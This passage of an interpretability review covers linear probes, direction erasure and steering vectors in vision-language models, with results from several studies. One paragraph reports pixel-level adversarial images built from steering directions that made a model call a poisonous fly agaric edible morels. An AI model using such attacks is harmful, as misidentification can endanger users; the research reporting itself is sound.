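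### Other studies of the gap

Zhang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2024. A linear probe on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but the model named the correct class in only 22.8% of its free answers. Part of this gap came from wording, since an answer counted only if it contained the class label. Scoring every class name by its probability, and correcting for names that are likely without any image, raised the model's accuracy to 47.6%. The remaining gap of about 30 points was smaller for classes that were common in the training data, which suggests that the model had seen too few examples linking images of rarer classes to their names. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that linear probes after the projector reached at least 99.58% accuracy on two simple visual tasks that the VLMs often failed.

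In all these comparisons, the probe has trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the exact task, and the model has not. This extra training may explain part of the gap.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this objection because most of its readouts need no training. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first image and the model must choose the same point from four candidates in a second image. The readout picks the candidate whose encoder features are most similar to those of the marked point. With the DINOv2 encoder, it was correct 81.9% of the time. A VLM built on the same frozen encoder was correct 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. In another task, judging which of two objects is closer, the readout included a trained component and scored 88.7%, while the VLM scored 65.3%.

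Fu and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones. The distribution of answers hardly changed, so the models seem to have relied largely on the language model's preference for certain options. The readouts generally still worked at the projector and across the decoder layers. When the researchers fine-tuned one component at a time, with equal numbers of trainable parameters, training the language model helped most.

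*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) uses Bongard problems, in which a model sees six images that follow a rule and six that break it, and must say which group a new image belongs to. The probe averages the encoder features of each group and assigns the new image to the closer average. Most models' own answers were not significantly better than this simple probe's. This result counts ties, so it does not mean that most models did worse than the probe.

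Phi-3.5-vision did much worse than the probe in one setting, scoring 59.0% against 84.0%. Arranging the images differently in the prompt alone raised its accuracy to 79.4%. Vompa and colleagues then trained a few extra vectors and placed them after the images, where they cannot affect the image tokens, and accuracy reached 94.2%. The image tokens already contained enough information, but the model needed a better instruction for using it.

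*VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs did better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes found enough information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap.

### Erasing a direction

Probe accuracy and correct answers can also agree without the model using the direction that the probe found. In their survey, Lin and colleagues class linear probing as a passive diagnostic tool, in contrast to methods that change the activations and observe the effect. One such method is steering, which Theodoridis and colleagues used with their probes. Another is erasing the direction. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, then

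$$x' = x - \frac{(x-\mu)^\top w}{w^\top w}\, w$$

gives every image the same value along $w$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. As with steering, weights from rescaled activations need converting first.

After the original probe's direction is removed, that probe gives every image the same score. A new probe may still succeed, because other directions can contain the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues, who removed biases from word embeddings, therefore trained a new probe after each erasure and removed its direction as well, until probes no longer beat chance.

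Qwen3-VL answers the question about the blinkers perfectly. If it relies on the probe's direction at the last token, erasing that direction there should lower its accuracy towards 50%. InternVL3.5 is already at 50%, so the same erasure should make little difference. In both models, answers to unrelated questions should stay the same, and erasing an equal number of random directions should not reduce accuracy. Without these two controls, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the intervention damaged the model.

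If the answers do not change, the conclusion is less certain. By a middle layer, attention heads may already have copied the information from the image tokens to the question tokens, where editing the image tokens cannot remove it. The erasure may also leave a non-linear version of the information that later layers can still use.

### What a low score leaves open

Low probe scores need the same caution. Qwen2.5-VL 72B answered 93.6% of one set of Bongard problems correctly, while Vompa and colleagues' probe on the averaged image tokens of its last layer reached only 74.8%. The model was plainly using information that this probe missed. Averaging the tokens may have hidden that information, or detecting it may have required more than a comparison with two group averages.

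*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* points out that when probes on averaged features score close to the shuffled probes, they have recovered little, but the features may still contain information. Fu and colleagues likewise note that a language model might use visual features through a procedure their readouts do not imitate.

A probe trained on too few examples can miss a usable direction, even at the last token after the final normalisation, where a low score is most informative. DriveFusionQA counted pedestrians correctly in 83.4% of images at 5 metres, slightly more often than the probe trained on the model's final vector, which was correct in 82.2%.

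## Choosing a direction to steer with

To make a model describe a dog that is not in the photograph, an experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations. This vector can be the weights of a trained probe or the difference in mean activation between images with and without dogs. The two can point in quite different directions, because a probe's weights only have to separate the two classes, not move an activation from one to the other as steering requires.

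### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Within each class, both have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. On average, images with a dog are higher by 1 in the first coordinate and no different in the second:

$$d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One can picture the second coordinate as the brightness of the scene and the first as a mixture of brightness and dog. If both classes are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has the weights

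$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative weight on brightness helps because it cancels much of the brightness in the first coordinate. Along $w$, the class means are 1.67 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.00 along $d$. If both classes are equally common, using $w$ instead of $d$ raises accuracy from 69% to 80%. But $w$ points about 39 degrees away from $d$ (a cosine of 0.78).

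Suppose we want to raise the first coordinate of the average activation for images without a dog by 1. Adding $d$ does this and gives the average activation for images with a dog. Adding enough of $w$ to raise the first coordinate by 1 also lowers the second by 0.8, so the scene gains a dog and gets darker. The resulting activation is unusual too, because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together.

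Comparing the two edits by the probe's own score would hide this problem. The score rises by 2.78 when the experimenter adds $d$ and by 4.56 when they add the scaled version of $w$, so the edit with the side effect looks stronger. A fair test of a steering vector is based instead on the text the model writes.

### Getting back to the mean difference

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. In its simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights. Anyone who used the weights to locate the brain signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

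Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. In the dog example, this gives back the mean difference exactly:

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 - 0.8 \times 2.22 \\ 0.8 \times 2.78 - 2.22 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The general formula, as *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* states it, is

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

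where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the classifier's outputs. With a single output, the last factor is just a number and affects only the length of the result. Pooling the two classes in $\Sigma_x$ also changes only the length in this example.

For a decoder with 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma_x$ has almost 17 million entries, but $\Sigma_x w$ can be computed without it. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between the corresponding entry of the activation and the probe's score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, another brain study, calculates it this way.

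Someone who still has the labels can find a direction without the probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes regressing each entry of the activation on the label, instead of the label on the activation. With two classes, this regression gives the difference between their mean activations.

Real probes usually lie between $w$ and $d$, because a penalty on large weights pulls them towards the mean difference. In ridge regression, the penalty in effect replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$. With $\lambda = 1$, the cosine in the example rises from 0.78 to 0.93, and the two directions converge as the penalty grows further. Two studies that steer "with probe weights" may therefore be testing rather different vectors if their penalties differ.

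The difference in means has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of images. If most of the dogs stand on grass, adding it will add grass along with the dog. Unlike a difference in means, a probe can learn to discount the background if it is trained on enough dogs without grass. The example avoids this problem only because the dog is the sole difference between its two classes.

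### Weights from a standardised probe

If the experimenter rescaled the activations before training, the probe's weights need converting before use. The probe computes

$$w^\top \left( \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \right) + b = \left( \frac{w}{\sigma} \right)^{\!\top} x + \text{constant},$$

with the division taken entry by entry, so its weights on the original activations are $w/\sigma$. Theodoridis and colleagues made this conversion for their driving scenes and then scaled the result to length 1:

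$$s = \frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}.$$

Dividing the probe's weights by the standard deviations, which gives $w/\sigma$, is the right conversion for reading or erasing a concept. A shift requires multiplying by them instead, which gives $\sigma w$. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. The weights on the original activations are then 1 and 0.1, but moving both entries by one standard deviation means adding 1 to the first and 10 to the second. If the entries are uncorrelated, the covariance step also gives $\sigma w$, because it multiplies $w/\sigma$ by the variances $\sigma^2$. A steering vector built from $w/\sigma$ puts most of its length into entries that normally vary little.

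### Steering driving scenes with probe weights

Despite these concerns, probe weights often worked as steering directions. Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the weights of the best probes from their ten runs. They steered each of their six models on 50 images per task, all showing the object at the shortest distance. For counting, they used the weights for "two" minus the weights for "one". The steered models described each image briefly. For the blinker and side-of-the-road tasks, the prompt also asked about the detail in question, because the descriptions rarely mentioned it otherwise.

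The probe's input was the average image token concatenated with the last token, so the steering vector had two halves. The researchers added the first half to every image token and sometimes added the second half to the last token. They steered at the earliest decoder layer where the probe was accurate. In the published examples for presence and counting, this was usually layer 1, where they changed only the image tokens. For the two left-or-right tasks, they steered at later layers, such as layer 27, and also changed the last token because it may already hold the answer by then.

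They tried five strengths on each image and counted it as a success if at least one steered description changed to the target while the rest stayed accurate. They left out images where the unsteered description did not mention the concept.

| Model | Pedestrian present | Barrel present | Number of pedestrians | Number of barrels | Lit blinker | Side of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 94% (47/50) | 100% (50/50) | 94% (45/48) | 60% (30/50) | 77% (36/47) | 100% (48/48) |
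| InternVL3.5 | 100% (50/50) | 100% (48/48) | 75% (36/48) | 43% (20/47) | 84% (26/31) | 88% (43/49) |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% (50/50) | 100% (49/49) | 74% (34/46) | 71% (35/49) | 97% (32/33) | 100% (49/49) |
| VST, supervised fine-tuning only | 100% (50/50) | 100% (46/46) | 98% (47/48) | 71% (35/49) | 97% (37/38) | 100% (49/49) |
| VST, with reinforcement learning | 100% (50/50) | 100% (38/38) | 78% (36/46) | 64% (29/45) | 100% (42/42) | 88% (43/49) |
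| DriveFusionQA | 100% (40/40) | 100% (5/5) | 8% (3/38) | 0% (0/5) | 88% (15/17) | 100% (45/45) |

The table omits orientation because steering did not have the expected effect there. This is unsurprising for pedestrians, because the probes could barely detect which way they were walking. The bicycle probes were moderately accurate, clearly better than the pedestrian ones, but their directions still failed as steering vectors.

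The counting results also show that accurate probes don't guarantee effective steering. Probes predicted the number of barrels more accurately than the number of pedestrians, yet every model was easier to steer on pedestrians. In DriveFusionQA, counting probes did well but steering almost never worked, and the model tended to answer with stock phrases about driving forward slowly. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened the influence of count information on the model's output, although they did not search thoroughly for better layers or steering strengths.

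The high success rates are somewhat inflated because each image had five chances to succeed. There is also no comparison with random vectors of the same length or with differences in means, so the results show that probe weights can steer these models, but not that probe weights are the best choice.

Some of the published examples show side effects. When steering removed a pedestrian from Ovis2.5's description, a stop sign also became a yield sign. When steering turned one traffic barrel into two in VST's description, the barrels also became cones. The two-dimensional example predicts changes like these, but ordinary variation between two descriptions could also produce them.

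### Taking the direction from the decoder

Probe weights and class means are both calculated from the activations alone, without the decoder, which has to turn the edited activation into words. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) instead obtains the direction from the decoder, by finding which change to the image tokens would most increase the score of the desired answer.

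The method starts with a question, such as which word best describes the colour of an object. For a fixed question $\pi$, the decoder is a function $f_\pi$ that takes the image tokens $V$ and returns the vector at the last token. The score of each answer $t$ is $\gamma_t^\top f_\pi(V)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the output vector of $t$. The function $f_\pi$ is far from linear, but a linear approximation may be good enough for small changes to $V$.

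The coefficients of that approximation form the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every entry of the output for a small change in every entry of the input. An image has many tokens, so de Senneville and colleagues first average the ones that cover the object. If $M$ is the set of those tokens, then

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} v_i, \qquad J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_V\!\left[ \frac{\partial f_\pi(V)}{\partial \hat{v}} \right].$$

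The expectation is an average over a small set of images, so the matrix depends less on any one image. Using a single matrix for the whole object relies on the simplifying assumptions that the background does not affect the answer and that every token on the object contributes equally.

To change the answer from a source word to a target word, one takes the difference between their output vectors and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian:

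$$\delta = J_\pi^\top (\gamma_{\text{target}} - \gamma_{\text{source}}), \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i + \alpha \lVert \hat{v} \rVert \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert} \quad \text{for } i \in M.$$

In the linear approximation, adding a vector $u$ to the object's tokens raises the target's score relative to the source's by $\delta^\top u$. As far as the approximation holds, a vector of a given length should raise this difference most when it points along $\delta$.

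The direction $\delta$ is also a reading direction, but it is read by the decoder rather than a probe. If the decoder in the dog example also subtracted brightness to detect dogs, $\delta$ would resemble $w$, and adding it would be an efficient way to make the model output "dog". The formula doesn't prevent the edit from also changing the model's answer about the lighting, so that has to be tested separately.

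Steering needs only the product of the transposed Jacobian and a word's output vector, which takes one backward pass through the decoder for each word and image. Computing the full Jacobian takes one pass for each of the decoder's dimensions, or 2,560 passes for Qwen3-VL-4B. On a Tesla V100, an older graphics card, the full Jacobian took 185 seconds per image, while the product for a yes-or-no question took 0.37 seconds.

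The matrix also works as a probe. It assigns the answer $t$ the score

$$z_t = \gamma_t^\top J_\pi (\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0),$$

where $\hat{v}_0$ is the average over the images used for estimation. A full linear approximation would add a constant for each word, but this constant favoured common words and those that appeared among the estimation images. In one case, it made "gray" about 49 times as likely as "silver". De Senneville and colleagues therefore dropped it from the score. When the question allows any word as an answer, they still use it to narrow the vocabulary, to 200 words for attributes and 5,000 for object names.

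For open questions, they also stop one layer before the end. In the last layer, inputs that lead to the same next word have almost identical vectors, so small changes barely affect the output until it jumps to another word. Stopping earlier raised reading accuracy on attributes from 61.9% to 75.5%.

### Reading against steering in Qwen3-VL-4B

De Senneville and colleagues compared several methods for choosing a direction on photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset of labelled objects and their properties. The tests covered colour, material, shape, activity and object name, with four concepts for each. Methods that need examples received them for all four concepts. In the reading test, each method had to pick the correct concept from the four. In the steering test, it had to change the model's answer to a randomly chosen target, using a vector with the same length as the object's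 average image vector ($\alpha = 1$). The steering questions were worded differently from those used to estimate the Jacobian.

The baselines were a ridge-regression probe, class means, and a comparison of the image vectors with the word embeddings at the decoder's input. Each cell lists reading accuracy, then steering success, both in percent.

| Direction | Examples per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
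|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 16 | 49.4 / 19.8 | 59.9 / 27.0 | 39.9 / 21.8 | 70.3 / 14.9 | 84.0 / 21.3 |
| Class means | 256 | – / 39.8 | – / 42.3 | – / 35.0 | – / 31.7 | – / 28.0 |
| Trained probe | 16 | 55.0 / 26.0 | 63.6 / 22.5 | 51.9 / 23.3 | 80.3 / 15.4 | 86.8 / 9.7 |
| Trained probe | 256 | – / 57.0 | – / 50.7 | – / 42.8 | – / 44.2 | – / 5.0 |
| Word embeddings | 0 | 51.7 / 6.8 | 64.5 / 15.0 | 41.3 / 15.3 | 53.3 / 4.3 | 61.4 / 4.7 |
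| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 1 | 69.3 / 75.2 | 73.5 / 76.5 | 63.3 / 82.0 | 82.0 / 57.2 | 77.6 / 27.5 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 72.5 / 83.5 | 78.9 / 82.2 | 65.5 / 86.3 | 84.9 / 80.3 | 78.7 / 43.8 |

Reading and steering differ most clearly in the last column. With 16 examples per concept, the trained probe names objects most accurately, at 86.8% compared with the model's own 82.3%, but steering with its weights changes the model's answer to the target in only 9.7% of cases. Decoder-as-a-Probe names objects less accurately, at 78.7%, but changes the answer to the target in 43.8% of cases. The reading scores for names are less impressive than they look, because one of the four names accounts for more than 60% of the model's answers.

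With 256 examples, the trained probe steers better than class means on all four kinds of attribute, by 8 to 17 percentage points. On names, the probe reaches only 5.0%, compared with 28.0% for class means. De Senneville and colleagues cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which class means steered text models better than probes did, but here that holds only for names.

The two-dimensional example may explain both results. Photographs of yellow objects differ from photographs of blue ones in much more than colour, since bananas and taxis are common in one set and rare in the other. The difference in means includes all these differences, while a probe with enough examples can learn to exclude some of them. For object names, the edit has to change those other features too. A probe can identify an object from a few distinctive details, and adding only those details may leave most of the original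 object in place.

De Senneville and colleagues say that with few examples, the trained probe and class means mostly pick up what the object is, because object identity is the most prominent information in the image vectors. With Decoder-as-a-Probe, the question determines which attribute to focus on. This may be why, with a single example per concept, it steered every kind of attribute better than the 256-example probe did.

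The researchers also tested 570 attributes one at a time with yes-or-no questions. With 16 positive and 16 negative examples, the trained probe detected them almost as well as the new method (69.6% against 73.7%), but flipped the model's answer much less often (38.6% against 89.5%).

Word embeddings identify materials slightly better than the 16-example probe does, but steering with them has almost no effect. An image vector at the model's input can be closer to the embedding of "wooden" than to that of "metal" even if the difference between the two embeddings poorly matches the difference between image vectors for wooden and metal objects.

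Class means and trained probes need examples of the target concept. Decoder-as-a-Probe can use the output vector of any word, including words for concepts absent from the images used to estimate it. With 16 examples of each of the original four concepts, it steered successfully towards new colours in 25.2% of cases, new materials in 42.3% and new object names in 20.7%. Word embeddings succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases.

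The new method does not need labels, but the main experiment used them to choose its images. When the researchers chose images at random instead, reading accuracy for attributes hardly changed, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 73.7% to 66.7%, probably because random photographs rarely show any given attribute. Someone interested in a rare concept still has to find a few images of it.

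### Changes to other answers

A direction that changes the colour a model reports for a taxi is less useful if it also makes the model call the taxi a bus. To compare side effects fairly, de Senneville and colleagues set each method to the strength at which it succeeded 40% of the time, then asked the model about unrelated attributes and the object's name. The table gives the percentage of these answers that changed.

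| Direction | Yes-or-no attributes: unrelated attribute | Yes-or-no attributes: object name | Four kinds of attribute: unrelated attribute | Four kinds of attribute: object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 6.3 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 23.1 |
| Trained probe | 6.2 | 16.8 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 1 example | 3.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 examples | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 |

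In the first two columns, the trained probe and class means had 16 examples, and the new method changed the object's name about a quarter as often. In the last two columns, they had 256 examples, and the trained probe came close to the new method. Much of the trained probe's disadvantage therefore seems to come from having too little data.

Class means had the most side effects in every column, the opposite of what the two-dimensional example suggests, where the classes differ only in the dog. In ordinary photographs, the difference in means includes the typical object as well as the colour, which would explain why steering with it changed the object's name in 23.1% of cases. Class means might do much better with counterfactual pairs like those from the driving simulator.

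### A new word or a new perception

Decoder-as-a-Probe builds its direction from a word's output vector, so the edit might make the model more likely to say "yellow" without changing anything else about how it handles the image. To test this, De Senneville and colleagues steered with the same English-derived directions but asked the question in Chinese. Steering still succeeded 83.0% to 93.8% of the time across the four kinds of attribute, so the effect does not depend on the English word.

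For object names, it dropped from 43.8% to 11.7%. So part of the effect in English may have been on the word alone. But it also fell for class means with 256 examples, from 28.0% to 10.8%. Class means use no output vectors, so the Chinese naming test may just be harder.

Answers to indirect questions support the same conclusion. When the researchers steered a wooden dock towards glass, the model said that one could see the water through the floor. After they removed "blurry" from a taxi that the model had described as moving, the model said the taxi had stopped. Both answers require the model to infer something from the changed attribute. These are selected examples, though. The researchers chose one with four simultaneous changes because it worked well, and they noted that such results vary with the prompt.

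The directions can also guide a search for small pixel changes that move the encoder's output along the chosen direction, without directly editing the model's activations. An altered photograph of a dress led Ministral 3 3B to describe the dress as not in good condition, and larger models of the same family gave similar answers. In a second example, a 14-billion-parameter model misidentified a poisonous fly agaric as young morels, which are edible, although this required visible noise. These two examples show that the directions correspond to something an image can contain, but not how often such attacks succeed.

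Another test is whether a partial edit produces a meaningful intermediate. In their weekday study, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that moving between two days in Llama-3.1-8B passed through activations with no meaning of their own. De Senneville and colleagues generated a sequence of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow to red, and other sequences that changed a shape or a person's posture. The image vectors also moved gradually, roughly in a straight line between the two concept directions. For these attributes, a weak edit may therefore correspond to a real intermediate such as orange, at least at the decoder's input.

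### Where the linear approximation fails

The linear version of the decoder is only a rough approximation. When any word was allowed as an answer, its first choice matched the model's answer in only about a third of cases. Near misses such as "vehicle" for "car" explain some of the disagreement, and the model's answer was among its top five choices in 50 to 65% of cases. The linear version still yields good steering vectors, perhaps because steering only requires the direction in which the score rises.

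Some concepts are hard to detect with any of the linear methods. The model recognised "laughing" correctly in 95.1% of cases, while the best linear probe reached 65.9%. The gap was larger for "black haired", with 93.9% for the model and 61.0% for the probe. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that averaging over an object's tokens hides such details, because a face or a person's hair covers only a few of them.

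Other failures come from the wording of answers and questions. The method uses only the first token of an answer, so it can't separate "riding horse" from "riding bike" unless the researcher asks a yes-or-no question. "Maroon" isn't a single token in the vocabulary, and steering towards it failed in all 19 attempts, 11 of which produced "brown". A question about what "state" an object was in produced the names of American states.

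A single Jacobian works better for some questions than for others. A matrix estimated from one kind of attribute can be used to read the others well above chance, but for activities and object names, accuracy can fall by up to 28 percentage points. Part of this drop remained when all the matrices came from the same photographs and only the question differed.

### Other models and deeper layers

The new method's advantage at steering attributes held in the other four models that de Senneville and colleagues tested, all with about 8 billion parameters. With 16 examples, success at changing colours ranged from 69.8% to 77.0%. Results for object names were less consistent. In InternVL3.5, class means with 256 examples slightly beat the new method, 18.0% to 17.2%.

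Whether the trained probe or the difference between class means steers better depends more on the model. The ranking was the same in Qwen3-VL-8B as in Qwen3-VL-4B. In Idefics3 and Ministral 3, the two steered almost equally well on most attributes. The probe's penalty may explain this, because the researchers tuned it on Qwen3-VL-4B and reused it unchanged. If activations in the other models vary less, the same penalty pulls the probe much closer to the mean difference.

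All these edits take place at the decoder's input, and the ranking may differ at deeper layers. At the input, a single matrix, the Jacobian, approximates nearly the whole decoder, so it should be least accurate there. It may become more accurate deeper in the decoder, where fewer layers remain. After the last layer and its normalisation, no approximation is needed, and the method's direction is the difference between the two words' output vectors.

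Probes and class means also differ between layers. In the driving scenes, the lit blinker became linearly decodable only in the decoder's middle layers, so a direction from an early layer would have captured little information about it.

Much of the other work on steering VLMs uses differences in means inside the decoder. Rajaram and colleagues added them to the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) added them at the last token. The comparison at the input does not show whether another direction would have worked better in either place.

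## Steering at the image tokens

An edit at the decoder's input passes through every layer before the model writes a word, while an edit at layer 20 can affect only later layers, and only if they still take information from the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B at several depths, so their experiment shows both how steering changes the model's answers and how far into the decoder it still works.

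### Building and adding the vector

The researchers randomly chose two ImageNet classes, a source and a target. They ran photographs of both through the model and averaged the image tokens at one layer, as they had for their probes. The steering vector is the average for the target class minus the average for the source class. This difference in means does not use the probes' weights.

They then gave the model a photograph from the source class and added the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every image token at the layer the vector came from. With $\alpha = 1$, this moves the average image token of a typical source photograph to that of a typical target photograph. It preserves the differences between tokens and whatever distinguishes this photograph from others of its class. The model processes the image tokens only once and reuses the stored results for every word it writes,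 so one edit affects the whole answer.

The model then answered nine set questions, each with a 200-token answer. Most are open, such as what the image shows, where one would most likely encounter its subject, and how one might explain the image to a child. Three name a class, such as whether the image is more related to the source or to the target. The variety is useful because a vector might only make the word "pizza" more likely, and that alone would not lead the model to give the size of a pizza when asked how large the main subject usually is.

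The paper is inconsistent about the number of class pairs. The main text describes 50 steering vectors, each from a random pair, but the appendix describes 200 random pairs. Both are tiny samples of the roughly one million ordered pairs possible with 1,000 classes, but choosing pairs at random kept the researchers from favouring those that steer well.

### Two scores and a trade-off

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave every answer two ratings, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The *steering score* measures how far the answer moved from the source class towards the target. The *coherence score* measures whether the answer is well-formed text. A flawless description of the target would get the maximum on both. An empty answer would get the minimum coherence score but a neutral steering score, since it favours neither class.

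Neither score is enough by itself. Without steering, the text is coherent but describes the source. As $\alpha$ grows, the answers move towards the target, but past some point the text deteriorates. Rajaram and colleagues therefore tried a range of strengths, plotted the two scores against each other and kept the Pareto frontier, the points that no other point beats on both scores. One set of vectors is better than another if it gives more steering at the same coherence. Comparing whole curves also avoids having to match strengths between layers, such as 8 and 20, as long as the tested range is wide enough for both.

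To check the automatic judge, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To test its coherence grades, they sampled 600 answers across those grades, including 100 from the unsteered model. They paired answers to the same question and collected ten votes per pair on which was more coherent. To test its steering scores, they asked people to read an answer and pick which of four classes it matched best: the source, the target or one of two unrelated classes. In both tests, human choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores.

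This is good evidence that the judge can recognise well-formed text and tell which class an answer is about. But the people who compared answers for coherence judged how well they were written, not how accurately they described the photograph. A fluent description of something that isn't in the image can therefore get full marks for coherence. This is desirable in a steering experiment, but it is a problem when the same score is used to find where the model stores image information.

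The questions that name a class are a smaller concern. An unsteered model may well mention pizza when asked about pizza, so steered and unsteered answers to the same question need to be compared.

### From hay bales to a picnic

When Rajaram and colleagues steered the image tokens of a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but adding food. Four other examples show what the model wrote at two steering strengths.

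| Photograph | Target | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chicken standing on leaves | Pizza | A roasted chicken on dried leaves or herbs | A thick-crust pizza on a wooden surface |
| Two lions | Backpack | Two people in lion costumes | Two people wearing backpacks |
| A pot on a stove | Groom | A person's hands holding the pot | A man in a suit at a podium |
| A basketball player | Lemon | A person in a yellow top holding a yellow fruit | A person in a bright yellow top |

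The two lions become two people in lion costumes, so the number stays the same. The edited vectors probably contain features of both lions and people, and both make sense in a scene with costumes, even though such a scene is not visually halfway between lions and backpacks. The people may come from the way the vector was made, since photographs of backpacks often show someone wearing one.

The lemon example shows that steering can be too strong. The person holds something that could be a lemon at the weaker setting, but at the stronger one the fruit is gone and only the colour is left. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often steering overshoots like this.

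A separate test suggests that the class vectors consist mostly of relevant content. Rajaram and colleagues rebuilt them from the directions of an SAE they had trained on the same model. A combination of only 20 directions steered about as well as the full vector. The directions with positive weights belonged to features that respond to images of the target class, and those with negative weights belonged to features for the source class. A single SAE feature can make a smaller change. When the researchers activated a water-related feature on all the image tokens of a photograph of a cannon on dry land, the model kept the cannon and added a moat.

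### Why steering weakens with depth

Steering worked best in the early to middle layers of the decoder. Interventions of the same size had less effect on the answers in later layers. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the later layers no longer use the image tokens, because the decoder has already moved the image's content to the text tokens.

They tested this by zero-ablating every image token at one layer and measuring the coherence of the resulting description. Ablation in early layers severely damaged coherence. The damage declined steeply about halfway through the model and was negligible after layer 12 of 32. They describe this as a well-defined location of "information transfer".

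The result fits their explanation, but the test has two weaknesses that affect different parts of the conclusion.

Image tokens normally have large activations, and no photograph produces 576 or more vectors of zeros. Zeroing them at layer 3 ruins the text, but the cause may be either the loss of the image or the strangeness of the replacement. The collapse in early layers is therefore weak evidence about where the information is. This problem doesn't affect the result after layer 12, where even such a drastic intervention left the text intact.

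The late result has a different problem, because the coherence score does not depend on the photograph. If zeroing at layer 14 made the model leave out the dog's colour or describe a cat instead, the description would still be good English and its coherence score would not change. The experiment shows that the model can write fluently without its image tokens after layer 12, but not that it still describes the right image. The steering results provide some evidence about content, because the steering score depends on what the answer is about, and it also fell with depth.

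Even if the content were intact, that would not show that all of it had moved to the question by layer 12, because zeroing the image tokens at layer 14 leaves their activations in the first 13 layers unchanged. Each new word the model writes also passes through those layers and can take information directly from the image tokens there. "After layer 12" refers to depth in the network, so the model may still need the image throughout its answer.

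### Measuring content instead of coherence

Researchers can address both weaknesses. They can replace image tokens with an average image token instead of zeros, or leave the vectors unchanged and block access to them. They can also count correct answers instead of rating the prose.

Blocking access is called attention knockout. An attention head computes its weights from the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ of the tokens, and the experimenter adds a mask $M$ before the softmax:

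$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M \right), \qquad M_{pq} = -\infty \text{ if position } p \text{ may not use position } q.$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one. The image tokens keep their normal activations.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) applied this to InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked for two descriptions of each of 80 photographs, one with the model running normally and one with some of its connections blocked. GPT-4 listed the physical objects in both descriptions, and the researchers calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of the first description's objects that appear in the second with the share of the second's objects that appear in the first. GPT-4's lists agreed with human judgements about 96% of the time. A nearly undisturbed model scores about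 0.8 rather than 1 because it is sometimes unclear what counts as the same object.

Blocking access to the image tokens from layer 40 of InternVL2-76B onwards hardly changed the score. The score rose steeply as the start of the block moved from layer 20 to layer 40. Allowing access only in layers 20 to 40 gave scores of 0.75 to 0.81, close to those of the intact model, so a quarter of the 80 layers was nearly sufficient. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important range was layers 4 to 20.

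This supports the general picture of Rajaram and colleagues with a measure that does depend on the image. But LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same number of layers as LLaVA-NeXT 7B, and its image tokens matter up to about layer 20, not 12. The two models may differ, or removing the image tokens between layers 12 and 20 may lose objects from the description without making it less fluent.

The same study also tested what the text tokens contain. In one condition, the words of the answer had no access to the image tokens at any layer and could get visual information only through the question, "describe the image". The model scored 0.4, about half the intact model's score. For a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it still mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel. The question tokens evidently contained the gist of the picture, even though the question's wording is the same for every image.

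In the reverse condition, the answer tokens had access to the image but the question tokens did not. The score fell to zero, and the model typically apologised that it could not describe images. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the question tokens are essential to representing the image. The apologies suggest that the question tokens may also determine whether the model treats the prompt as containing an image.

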